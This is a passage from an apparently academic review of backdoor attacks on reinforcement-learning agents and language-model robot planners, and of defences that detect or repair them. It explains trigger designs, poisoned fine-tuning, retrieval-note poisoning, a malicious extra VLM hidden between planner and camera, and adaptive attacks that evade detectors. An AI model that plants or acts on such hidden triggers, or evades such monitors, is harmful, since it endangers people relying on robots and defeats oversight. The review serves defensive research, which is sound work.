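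Filtering the input does not work well either. An opponent who pauses or bends an arm is making a legal move, so the observation contains nothing foreign to the game. A defender cannot safely mask any part of the input, because the victim needs to know where its opponent is. Once the trigger is over, it remains only in the victim's memory, so cleaning the current observation would not remove the losing behaviour.

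### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the damage a backdoor does to search for its trigger. Once triggered, an agent collects less reward than a normal one, even if its opponent then stands still or moves at random. The defender can therefore train an opponent to cause this loss and examine the moves it learns. The search requires access to the game and the suspect agent's rewards, but not its weights.

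Each training game has two phases. In the first, the probing opponent plays for $N$ steps (40 for ants, 10 for humanoids), and its reward is the negative of the suspect agent's. In the second, it stands still for $M = 50$ steps while the defender measures what happens to the suspect. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent takes time to fail. In Guo and colleagues' trials, the loss of reward became clear only after about 40 steps.

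For humanoids, the sign of a backdoor is a fall. For ants, the defender adds up the suspect's lost reward and compares it with a threshold $T$:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R_t, \qquad T = \mathrm{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}.$$

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) come from 500 runs of the suspect against a motionless opponent. The probing opponent receives a large bonus if $R_{\text{sum}}$ reaches $T$ and an equally large penalty otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the successful moves more likely. The defender repeats the search with different random seeds and declares the agent backdoored if any search succeeds.

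This calibration assumes that a motionless opponent does not trigger the backdoor, but standing still was the trigger in the original BackdooRL experiments. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem because they gave each of their test agents a random trigger instead. If an ant had the original trigger, the reference runs would probably contain the backdoored behaviour and make the threshold too high.

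The tests covered the same four games, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each. *PolicyCleanse* classified all of them correctly within 2,500 training iterations. Single searches were much less reliable, with success rates as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. If searches succeed independently, a defender needs 25 of them in the 11.6% case for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Guo and colleagues found that three seeds were enough to catch every agent in a separate test, so most agents must have been easier to catch than the 11.6% case. Running 2,500 iterations took about six hours on a consumer graphics card, and the first trigger usually appeared within 1,000 iterations, or a little over two hours.

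The Sumo result deserves less weight than the others. The backdoored Sumo agents had adapted so closely to normal opponents that almost any unusual movement could make them fail, including the movements of an untrained probing opponent.

To repair an agent, the defender takes the games in which the probing opponent triggered it and replaces each of the agent's bad actions with one that earns more reward. The agent then learns to imitate these corrected games, mixed with normal ones. This step does require the weights, and it took close to two hours per agent. The repaired agents' winning rates were at least 3% higher than those from Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning.

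Guo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who weakens the losing policy until the search no longer finds anything. The attacker evaded detection in all four games, but the attack lost at least 19.6% of its effect and the victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In three games, the victim failed hardly more often than an ordinary agent. Run to Goal with humanoids was the exception, so a weakened attack that gets past the search can still do some harm.

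### Plan2Cleanse: searching and repairing by planning

*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries possible sequences of moves in a simulator and explores the promising ones further. The defender needs a simulator of the game but doesn't need the weights or any retraining.

The tree starts from a state of the game, and each branch is a move that the opponent could make. Since the moves are continuous, the search samples them, sometimes from the whole range and sometimes from the region closest to the best move so far. A sequence of moves scores highly if the suspect agent loses reward after it, and the defender replays the best sequences to confirm that they work. A fall again counts as success for humanoids, and an unusually large loss of reward counts as success for ants.

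During play, the defender compares the opponent's moves with the sequences found earlier. If a move falls in a dangerous region, the planner tries several hundred variations of the agent's next few actions in the simulator and substitutes the best. Otherwise, the agent follows its original policy.

The experiments used both versions of Run to Goal, with ten backdoored agents for each and up to 1,000 simulated games per search. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger, which is not the same measure as the trigger detection rate over rollouts. It also gives the share of triggered games that the agent won after the repair.

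| Method | Trigger found, ants | Trigger found, humanoids | Games won, ants | Games won, humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 58.6% | 3.0% | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% | 40.3% | 39.7% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6% | 99.7% | 31.3% | 53.3% |

Neither method found a trigger in clean agents. The random search did as well as *PolicyCleanse* on ants, so finding a trigger for an ant may be easy, which makes the earlier success there look less impressive. The budget of 1,000 games put *PolicyCleanse* at a disadvantage, since its reported rate of about 80% was for 3,000 games. *Plan2Cleanse* also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger on humanoids, an average of 46, compared with 765 for *PolicyCleanse*.

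The repair results are mixed. On ants, *PolicyCleanse* restored more of the lost performance than *Plan2Cleanse*. On humanoids, *Plan2Cleanse* raised the winning rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of an agent with no backdoor. Removing a backdoor should not make an agent better than a clean one, so the planner, which looks ahead in the simulator, probably improves the agent's play in general. A clean agent with the same planner would be a fairer comparison.

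Looking ahead also takes time. Each corrected action in these games required about 2,000 simulated steps. The developers report the time taken only for a third test environment, a simulated mobile phone network, where a correction required 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds. At the same speed per step, a correction in Run to Goal would take about one second, which is too slow to help an agent that is already falling.

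In the phone network, a malicious device's sequence of signals acts as the trigger. When the backdoor responded to almost every trigger, *PolicyCleanse* found it in 94.9% of searches and *Plan2Cleanse* in 93.6%. When it responded only rarely, *PolicyCleanse* found it in 12.1% and *Plan2Cleanse* in 73.5%. An attacker might therefore gain more by making a backdoor unreliable than by disguising its trigger. No experiment in *Plan2Cleanse* tests an attacker who adapts to the planner.

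The method also works on Atari screens, where it blanks out one square at a time to find which one changes the agent's action. Its scores in Pong and Breakout were close to those of the filter by Bharti and colleagues. The comparison omits SHINE because the method's developers could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after writing to its first author.

### PolicyGuard: scoring each step by its uncertainty

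Without searching for the trigger, *PolicyGuard* learns how the suspect agent normally behaves and raises a suspicion score when the agent does something unfamiliar. The defender needs to record the agent in a clean environment but does not need access to its weights.

The model of normal behaviour is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that measures the uncertainty of each prediction as a posterior variance. The variance is small for inputs that resemble the training data and grows for inputs far from it. *PolicyGuard* trains the process on 20,000 recorded games to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions. The defender uses only the variance at each step, not the predicted reward.

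A difficulty is that the model expects a complete game, while the defender has to judge step $t$ before the rest has happened. *PolicyGuard* therefore takes the real game up to step $t$ and attaches the endings of $N$ recorded normal games, which gives $N$ artificial games with variances $\Sigma_t^{(1)}, \dots, \Sigma_t^{(N)}$ at that step. The suspicion score is their interquartile mean, the average of the middle half:

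$$U(s_t, a_t) = \mathrm{IQM}\left(\Sigma_t^{(1)}, \dots, \Sigma_t^{(N)}\right).$$

The paper includes a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than normal ones. But the theorem assumes that triggered steps lie further from the normal data, which is most of what a defender would want to know. The proof also relies on the inference that if the similarity to each reference point is smaller, the data explain less of the variance, which is not true for every positive definite matrix. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

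These tests used all four of Wang and colleagues' games. *PolicyGuard* had an average AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.796 for SHINE, which has to wait until the game ends, and 0.718 for *PolicyCleanse*. It did best in the three humanoid games (0.881 to 0.896) and was slightly behind SHINE on ants (0.766 against 0.781). *PolicyGuard*'s delay was about 9% shorter than SHINE's. The comparison with *PolicyCleanse* is somewhat unfair because that method is designed to assess a whole agent before use rather than a single step. On Atari agents with an image patch, *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.856, below the 0.900 of STRIP, which needs the policy's action probabilities.

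A second experiment reused the two-policy program with an explicit switch, assuming that a customer who reaches the agent through a remote interface cannot read its code. *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.878, while *PolicyCleanse* fell to 0.503, no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that optimisation fails because the backdoor was not planted by learning. But the probing opponent in *PolicyCleanse* needs only rewards, which a hard-coded backdoor also affects. Perhaps a more likely reason is that a trained network also responds to moves that resemble the trigger, whereas a switch can require the exact sequence, leaving the search no near misses to guide it.

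These AUCs are for single steps, taken in equal numbers from normal and backdoored play. The triggered steps come from the first four after activation, and a MuJoCo agent typically takes at least ten bad steps to fail, so an alarm could come in time. False alarms are the larger problem. *PolicyGuard* reports error rates at a fixed threshold only for Atari, where the method flagged about 10% of normal steps and caught 75% to 80% of triggered ones. At that rate, 20 independent normal steps would produce at least one false alarm 88% of the time. Noise is also a concern for robots, because detection became much worse once random input disturbances passed a moderate size.

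Adaptive attackers fared badly against *PolicyGuard* in the three games where the developers tested them. In Run to Goal with humanoids and in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker trained victims to respond to a trigger with losing actions, chosen to resemble normal ones and so keep the suspicion score low. The victims learned the backdoor only when more than 40% of the training games were poisoned, and then they played worse without the trigger and their suspicion scores rose well above normal. In Breakout, the attacker designed an image patch to keep the score low, but *PolicyGuard* still reached an AUC of 0.837 after the developers updated its model. *PolicyGuard* only detects, so the operator still needs a safe action to fall back on after an alarm.

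### Three defences and one attack

In competitive games, all three defences were tested against a single attack, BackdooRL, with variations. Guo and colleagues added victims that respond to the trigger by standing still or moving at random, *Plan2Cleanse* added new triggers, and *PolicyGuard* added the explicit switch. *PolicyGuard* describes BackdooRL as the only existing attack of its kind. *Plan2Cleanse* places several later attacks in the same family but does not test against them. One of these is *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), in which an attacker with limited access plants the backdoor through legitimate interactions with the victim.

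The three sets of results are therefore not independent evidence that defenders can handle action-sequence triggers. They may all depend heavily on one design choice, which is that the victim fails quickly. A humanoid that falls over within a few dozen steps loses a lot of reward and behaves in ways rarely seen in normal games, which suits all three methods. None of the three defences has been tested on a backdoor that, for example, makes the runner always pass the blocker on the left. This would give the attacker a useful advantage while reducing the runner's reward only slightly, and each action would look normal.

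The drop in the adaptive attacks' effectiveness may also be specific to BackdooRL. Guo and colleagues attribute part of it to the LSTM's short memory, which makes a slow failure hard to learn. If the victim had a longer memory, an attacker might be able to make it lose slowly enough to escape the search without making the attack much less effective.

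## Cooperating game teams with one backdoored member

A triggered agent in a two-player game loses its own match. In a team, it can also mislead teammates that have no backdoor, because each member chooses its actions partly by watching the others. An attacker may therefore need to tamper with only one agent to make the whole team lose.

### How the teams learn

On the StarCraft map 8m, trained agents control eight marines and fight a computer-controlled enemy. The team earns points for damaging enemy units, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for a win. Each marine has a limited view, so its network includes a memory of what it saw earlier.

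The agents train together but act separately. During training, an algorithm estimates the value $Q_{tot}$ of the team's combined action from the value $Q_i$ that each agent assigns to its own. VDN (value-decomposition networks) adds the values up:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i.$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises, so $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i \ge 0$. Under either rule, if each agent picks the action with its own highest estimated value, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimated team value. The agents have trained only with teammates that do this, so they have no practice with one that works against them.

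### An enemy unit that paces back and forth

Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in one of the eight marines. The attacker retrains one agent in an already trained team and leaves the other seven unchanged. The attacker could be a participant who contributes an agent to a shared system, or a company that trains agents for customers.

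The trigger is the movement of one enemy unit over five time steps. The unit moves west, east, west and east, so its horizontal distance from the backdoored marine alternates between about 8.9 and 6.2, while its vertical offset stays within 0.1. Every move is legal, and no single observation contains the whole pattern. The marine recognises the pattern using its memory of earlier steps, and the attack starts only when the pattern is complete.

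For the next 20 steps, the attacker replaces the team reward $R_t$ with

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,(R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t) + \lambda\, r_t^{I}, \qquad r_t^{I} = \sum_{i \ne k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_{i,t+1} \ne a_{i,t+1}\right].$$

The term in brackets reverses the team reward, so the backdoored agent $k$ earns most when the team does badly. The influence term $r_t^I$ counts the teammates whose next action changes because of what agent $k$ did, and the attacker rescales it to the same range. To compute it, the attacker runs the simulator for one step with agent $k$'s normal action, records what each teammate does next, then rewinds and repeats the step with the harmful action. The idea of counting only agent $k$'s influence on its teammates, and not theirs on agent $k$, comes from *Attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by adversarial minority influence*, by Li, Guo and colleagues.

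With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the trigger in 5% of training episodes, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.6% and a 3.7% change in clean performance for VDN, and 90.7% and 3.9% for QMIX. All four figures are changes in winning rate relative to a clean team, which wins 95.6% of battles with VDN and 96.8% with QMIX. The backdoored VDN team therefore won about 92% of battles without the trigger and 8% with it.

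The reversed reward accounts for most of the attack's success. On its own, it gave an ASR of 79.1% for VDN and 69.0% for QMIX, whereas the influence term alone gave 13.2% and 11.2%. Changing teammates' actions is of little use to an attacker unless the changes harm the team.

A recorded battle suggests how the team loses. Normally the marines concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, and in the clean battle four survived. After the trigger, the backdoored marine left the fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Two teammates moved to worse positions or stopped shooting, which left the others exposed. All seven teammates died before the backdoored marine did.

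The experiments lack an obvious control in which one marine stops fighting. A team that loses an eighth of its firepower will lose more battles even if nobody misleads the other seven, so the ASR alone cannot measure how much of the damage comes from misled teammates.

### BLAST

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, developed the attack further. They replaced the reversed reward with a target. The attacker records many battles, finds the step with the lowest team reward and stores what each agent observed immediately afterwards as its failure observation $o_i^{fail}$. The backdoored agent then earns more as its teammates' observations come closer to these:

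$$r_t^{FS} = -\sum_{i \ne k} \left\| \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{fail} \right\|_2.$$

The influence term is unchanged. The tests add two maps, 3m (three marines) and 2s3z (five units of two types), and a third algorithm, MAPPO, which trains each agent's own policy with a shared critic. The table gives the share of battles won.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | ASR |
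|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

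On 8m with VDN, the attack success rate rose from 91.6% in the 2024 paper to 96.7% in the 2025 paper, and the change in clean winning rate fell from 3.7% to 2.0%. The 2025 paper's figure for the change in clean performance is 1.6%, but it measures reward rather than winning rate, so it is not comparable with the 2024 figure.

MAPPO teams were harder to attack, and the backdoor hurt their normal play more. On 2s3z, the backdoored MAPPO team's win rate was 7 percentage points lower than a clean team's, a drop that a tester who knew the usual rate could notice. On 3m, one marine provides a third of the team's firepower, which makes the perfect ASR there less impressive.

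Better evidence that teammates are misled comes from Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders and each agent earns its own score. All the clean agents earned less during the attack period than in a game with the same random seed but no trigger. Most were also slow to recover, because the backdoored agent had drawn some of them to poor positions. However, this compares only one pair of games.

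Fang and colleagues tried three defences. Activation clustering failed, as it had on Atari agents, and so did spectral signatures, a related method for classifiers. Neither could separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones on 8m with VDN. BIRD, which looks for a trigger that makes the reward drop, detected two of nine backdoored models. The paper doesn't report how often BIRD flags clean teams, so these two detections may be weak evidence that it works.

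The BLAST paper attributes the defences' failures to the delay between trigger and attack. BIRD measures the reward while its candidate trigger is present, but BLAST does its damage afterwards. The paper's claim that all existing defences assume an immediate response is too broad, because PolicyCleanse already allows for a delayed failure in two-player games. A defender could try the same with a team by taking control of an enemy unit and searching for movements that precede the team's collapse. The BLAST tests do not include this search, which would be harder than in a two-player game because the movement has to happen at the right distance from the right marine.

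### Other ways to reach a whole team

Three other attacks show that a backdoor need not be in a single team member. According to Yu and colleagues, MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) plants it in every agent. During training, an expert model guides the poisoned agents' actions, and an altered team reward encourages the worst of them. Each agent that observes the trigger then misbehaves at once. The attacker needs more access than in BLAST but doesn't depend on how clean teammates react.

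One4All (Zheng et al., 2023) backdoors a single agent, which takes an action chosen by the attacker whenever a distance condition holds. An attacker can easily meet this condition, but it might also occur by accident. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) puts the backdoors in the teammates, and the attacker's own agent activates them. A separate policy learns which of this agent's actions affect the others' observations most efficiently.

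Co-Trojan, the attack in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, concerns agents that learn together but don't play together. Each agent trains in its own environment and shares its policy, and a learner averages the $N$ shared policies:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Several malicious participants each hide one part of the backdoor in the policy they contribute. The full backdoor forms only when the learner averages these policies, so inspecting each one separately may reveal nothing suspicious. A defender would also have to examine the averaged policy.

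The paper proves that the assembled policy differs from the intended one by at most $2LB$, where $L$ limits how sharply the policy responds to changes in its input and $B$ limits the size of the triggered states. This guarantee is limited, because a policy that ignored the trigger completely would satisfy the same bound if normal states also stay within $B$. The experiments are more convincing, because the assembled backdoor lowered the score in the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest about as much as TrojDRL did. The experiments did not include a detector, so the claim that the parts are harder to detect remains untested.

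### Scoring drift in the choice of actions

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the policy's output and makes no attempt to find the trigger. At each step, the policy assigns a probability $p_{t,k}$ to every action $k$. The defender records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of these probabilities in clean play, then computes a behavioural drift score:

$$z_{t,k} = (p_{t,k}-\mu_k)\,/\,(\sigma_k+\epsilon), \qquad \mathrm{BDS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{t,1}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2\right).$$

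$z_{t,k}$ measures how many standard deviations each of the $K$ probabilities lies from its clean average. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The detector judges a whole game by combining the average score with the share of steps whose score would be rare in clean play. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean games, which should give a false alarm rate of about 5% as long as conditions do not change.

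If the drift score exceeds its own 95th percentile for five steps in a row, *BehaviorGuard* replaces the policy's action with a reference action half the time. The reference is the most common action at the same step number in clean play, regardless of the current state. A fixed list of moves may work in an Atari game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but a robot whose cup has moved would need an action that fits the cup's new position.

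According to the paper, backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. To detect this drift, a defender needs a baseline from a different, clean policy, but under the threat model the defender has only the finished policy, which may be backdoored. If the defender records the baseline from that policy in trigger-free play, the baseline will include its permanent drift. The paper's term "clean executions" could mean either runs of a clean policy or trigger-free runs of the suspect one.

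When there are several agents, the detector computes a drift score for each and combines the scores. In competitive games it also measures the density change rate, which is how abruptly the statistical density of the drift scores changes from one step to the next. This helps because backdoored Sumo wrestlers follow a fixed losing strategy and have unusually uniform drift scores, whereas backdoored Atari agents have more widely spread scores than clean ones. In competitive games only the victim's actions can be replaced, while in cooperative games one alarm can lead to the whole team's actions being replaced.

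### Results in three settings

The single-agent tests used TrojDRL on four Atari games. The competitive tests used the attack by Wang and colleagues, and the cooperative tests used MARNet against teams trained with QMIX and with COMA, another algorithm that trains agents together. The table shows average scores for two of the Atari games and winning rates for the teams and two-player games. The trigger was present in every row except the top one.

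| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo | Run to Goal (ants) | QMIX team | COMA team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no trigger | 445.3 | 722.2 | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| None | 33.1 | 114.1 | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Retraining | 309.0 | 752.0 | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 23.2 | 396.7 | – | – | – | 25.9% | 21.6% |
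| FeatureRE | 31.0 | 509.5 | – | – | – | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| STRIP | 444.6 | 796.2 | – | – | – | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| Provable defence | 220.7 | 428.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| BIRD | 404.0 | 653.2 | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 570.9 | 951.5 | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 517.8 | 783.2 | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |

*BehaviorGuard* is competitive with SHINE in these results, but they don't support the abstract's claim that it consistently surpasses earlier methods. SHINE did better in both Atari games shown and on the QMIX team. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, the two were less than one percentage point apart. *BehaviorGuard* has a clearer advantage in speed. On Atari, preparation and 1,000 games took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE, and *BehaviorGuard* added about 18% to the running time of an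 undefended policy.

The guarded agent's Breakout scores are suspiciously high. It averaged 517.8 points with the trigger present and 465.2 without it, compared with 445.3 for the unguarded agent in clean play. Gaps this large over 1,000 games are unlikely to be due to chance. The reference actions may just be good Breakout moves, in which case part of the recovery doesn't come from removing a backdoor. Testing the list of reference actions by itself would have been a useful check.

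The provable defence, which filters each observation, has no multi-agent entry because, according to the paper, it supports only a single agent. Its guarantee also assumes a stable distribution of clean observations, and other agents can shift that distribution by changing their behaviour. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and STRIP have cooperative results but no competitive ones. The paper gives no reason, but a likely one is that all three examine individual inputs, whereas the competitive trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves. MARNet's trigger, a texture, suits them better. PolicyCleanse is missing altogether, although its developers designed it for these competitive games.

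The provable defence may also have had too little data. In the timing test it received ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or 20,000 steps at most, while Vyas and colleagues used 32,768 samples to make it work on Breakout. The defence more than halved the agent's score in clean play in this test.

The paper also compares three defences on more advanced attacks, using the share of lost performance that each restored:

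$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{triggered}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{triggered}}}.$$

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards kept within limits | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Patch that moves around the screen over four steps | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Team attack similar to BLAST | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

BIRD recovered 82% of the loss in the attack similar to BLAST, even though Fang and colleagues found that it detected only two of nine BLAST models. Both results could be right if BIRD's retraining helps a team even when BIRD hasn't found the trigger. Ordinary retraining raised the winning rate of the MARNet-attacked QMIX team from 21.9% to 82.6%. A defender who can retrain a team might therefore do so without waiting for a detector to confirm the backdoor.

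### Ordinary adaptation and triggered change

A detector for teams has to work even when agents change their behaviour for good reasons. Marines retreat when hurt or move to cover a teammate, and a change in one marine's actions soon changes the others'. *BehaviorGuard* claims that its drift measures remain reliable despite these changes.

Some of its evidence supports the claim. In competitive games, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered games with the density change rate and 45% to 52% without it. In trigger-free cooperative play, guarded teams won 98.5% of games with QMIX and 95.3% with COMA, about the same as unguarded teams, so mistaken interventions did little harm.

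The competitive results are hard to interpret, though. Those agents choose continuous joint movements, while the published drift score is computed from a probability for each of a fixed number of actions. The paper lists extending the drift constraint to continuous actions as future work and doesn't explain how the score worked in these games.

MARNet is also an easy test of whether a detector can recognise a backdoored agent in a team. Since every member carries the backdoor, agents that observe the texture change their behaviour immediately. In BLAST only one agent is backdoored, and the others respond normally to its strange behaviour. A clean marine that follows the backdoored one out of position may have the same drift score as one that follows a teammate in a sensible retreat. For the attack similar to BLAST, the paper reports how much performance the defence restored but not how often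 the detector raised correct or false alarms.

The paper does not specify how the defence combines the agents' scores, which could decide whether it works at all. Each agent's count of suspicious steps can reach at most five in a five-step window, and the team's combined count must also reach five to trigger the intervention. If the defence averages the counts, all eight marines would have to look suspicious at every step, so a single backdoored marine could not trigger it. If it takes the maximum, one marine is enough, though a single marine's unusual but innocent retreat could then cause the defence to override the whole team.

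The clean games in these tests come from familiar conditions. The developers acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require a new baseline, and that they have not tested attackers who try to keep drift low. Such attackers are plausible, since *Model and Method*, a paper on attacking cooperative teams during training, already limits the attacker's changes so that the other agents can't distinguish them from normal exploration.

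A fairer test would include trigger-free battles in which a teammate dies early or the enemy changes tactics, and count the false alarms. The rewinding procedure that Yu and colleagues use to plant their backdoor could help, because it measures how much a clean teammate's next action depends on what another agent just did. A defender could use it to compare teammates' reactions to a backdoored agent with their reactions to a clean marine that has to retreat.

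## Language-model planners and robot teams that exchange messages

Many robots take instructions in words, which a language model turns into a plan. If the instruction is to put a block in a bowl, the planner lists the steps: locate the block, pick it up, locate the bowl, put the block down. A perception module, often a vision-language model (VLM), finds each object in the camera image, and separate skills for grasping, moving and placing carry out the steps. The plan is text or code, so a defender can check it before the robot moves.

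This design also gives an attacker more places to target. The attacker can plant a backdoor in the weights of a fine-tuned planner, in the worked examples in its prompt or in the perception module, and can put the trigger in a document that the planner looks up.

### A fine-tuned planner

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted backdoors in GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2. They assume an attacker who fine-tunes a planner for driving or housework and publishes it. One driving test uses HighwayEnv, a simplified motorway simulator, and the other uses written descriptions of street scenes, mostly from the nuScenes collection of driving recordings. The planner reads a description, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The scores count single decisions rather than whole drives. In the third test, the planner writes short programs for a robot in VirtualHome,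 a simulated household.

The simplest trigger is a rare phrase in the planner's input. It worked in 100% of trials with all three models in both driving tests, and in VirtualHome it made the robot put a knife on the bed every time. Poisoning 7.5% of the training data was enough for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. But the attacker must break into the running system to insert the phrase.

The trigger can also be a scene, such as a grey rubbish bin in front of the car. The attacker then only needs to put a bin on the road, but this kind of trigger is harder to train into the model. The table shows how often the scene trigger worked, and how often similar scenes without the trigger activated the backdoor.

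| Model | Test | Accuracy after honest fine-tuning | Accuracy with backdoor | ASR | Activated by similar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HighwayEnv | 100% | 78.0% | 95.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | nuScenes | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA2 | HighwayEnv | 100% | 93.5% | 74.2% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA2 | nuScenes | 70.0% | 66.0% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM2 | HighwayEnv | 99.2% | 80.6% | 100% | 42.0% |
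| PaLM2 | nuScenes | 74.0% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

The six success rates for this attack range from 36% to 100%, although the abstract gives rates above 65% and up to 90%. The backdoor also lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on HighwayEnv by about 20 percentage points, which a buyer could notice by comparing them with a model fine-tuned without the backdoor.

The third attack uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the planner looks up stored notes on similar situations before it decides. The attacker adds a note that describes a scene accurately but contains the trigger phrase. When the car meets a similar scene, the system retrieves the note and the phrase activates the backdoor. Checking the notes for false statements would not expose the attack, because the added note is accurate. For a very specific scene, a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, the attack succeeded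 in 95.2% to 100% of HighwayEnv trials. For the plain grey bin, the rate was 35.5% because the system often retrieved other notes, but the attack worked every time the system retrieved the poisoned one.

Jiao and colleagues tried two defences at run time. The first placed clean notes next to the poisoned one. With two clean notes, PaLM2 mostly returned to normal decisions, but GPT-3.5 still followed the attacker almost every time with ten. The second was ONION, which deletes the words that fit worst with the rest of a text. Deleting ten words reduced the ASR of the phrase trigger from 100% to 24%, but accuracy fell from 74% to 64% and the process took almost eight times as long. When the trigger was the bin, ONION reduced the ASR only from 78% to 76%, because the description of the scene contains no odd words. The paper also discusses defences during fine-tuning, such as adversarial training,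 although its threat model gives the attacker control of that stage.

### Poisoned examples in the prompt

*Compromising LLM Driven Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a contextual backdoor, which is hidden in the worked examples in a planner's prompt and can also spread to the programs that the planner writes. A defective program might pass every test in one kitchen and fail in another that contains the object the attacker chose as the trigger.

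It is unclear how well this attack works outside a simulator. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports partial real-world tests, while *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as effective only in simulators.

Jiao and colleagues measured a related attack, BadChain, which also poisons the examples in a prompt. BadChain had succeeded in more than 85% of trials on average on general reasoning problems, but in only 5.6% to 48.4% against planners fine-tuned for driving. Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning protects against such attacks. But both the task and the model changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from fine-tuning. These figures may not apply to programs, because BadChain targets single answers.

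The operator can remove a contextual backdoor by restoring the examples from a trusted copy. Programs the robot has already saved would keep the defect, so the operator would have to regenerate them.

### An extra model between planner and camera

Many robot systems use a commercial model through a remote interface, where an attacker can't poison the training data. The TrojanRobot attack gets around this by adding another model between the planner and the perception module. The training data of the original models doesn't change, so screening it can't reveal the attack.

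The extra model stays inactive until an ordinary object, such as a compact disc, appears in the camera image. In one demonstration, it reversed the roles of the two objects in the instruction, so an arm told to put rubbish in a bin tried to put the bin in the rubbish. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a VLM for this purpose, but expected it to perform poorly in new scenes. Their improved version uses an ordinary large VLM with a malicious system prompt. Purification would not help against this version, because no model in the system has altered weights.

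They tested the attack on a UR3e industrial robot arm, using 18 instructions and policies built on four VLMs. They also tested it on other policies in simulators. They tried four defences and report that the attack is robust.

The attacker cannot modify or replace any existing module but can insert a new one, which takes more access than it first appears to because it requires control over how the system is assembled. Wang and colleagues imagine a customer who outsources the whole policy to a dishonest provider. If the customer could record the messages between modules, comparing them might expose the attack, because the perception module would receive a different request from the one the planner sent. A list of every model the system calls would also reveal the extra one.

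### A knife or a vase as the trigger

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents in which a single VLM both processes the camera images and plans. At each step, the model receives the current image and a written record of events so far, then chooses the next action from a fixed list. In one household simulator, VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a knife, which the agent picks up and puts on the sofa. In another, EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, which the agent drops on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

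The backdoored agent should switch policies when the trigger first comes into view, at step $\hat{t}$, and then stay with the attacker's plan:

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{benign}} & t < \hat{t}, \\ \pi^{\text{attack}} & t \ge \hat{t}. \end{cases}$$

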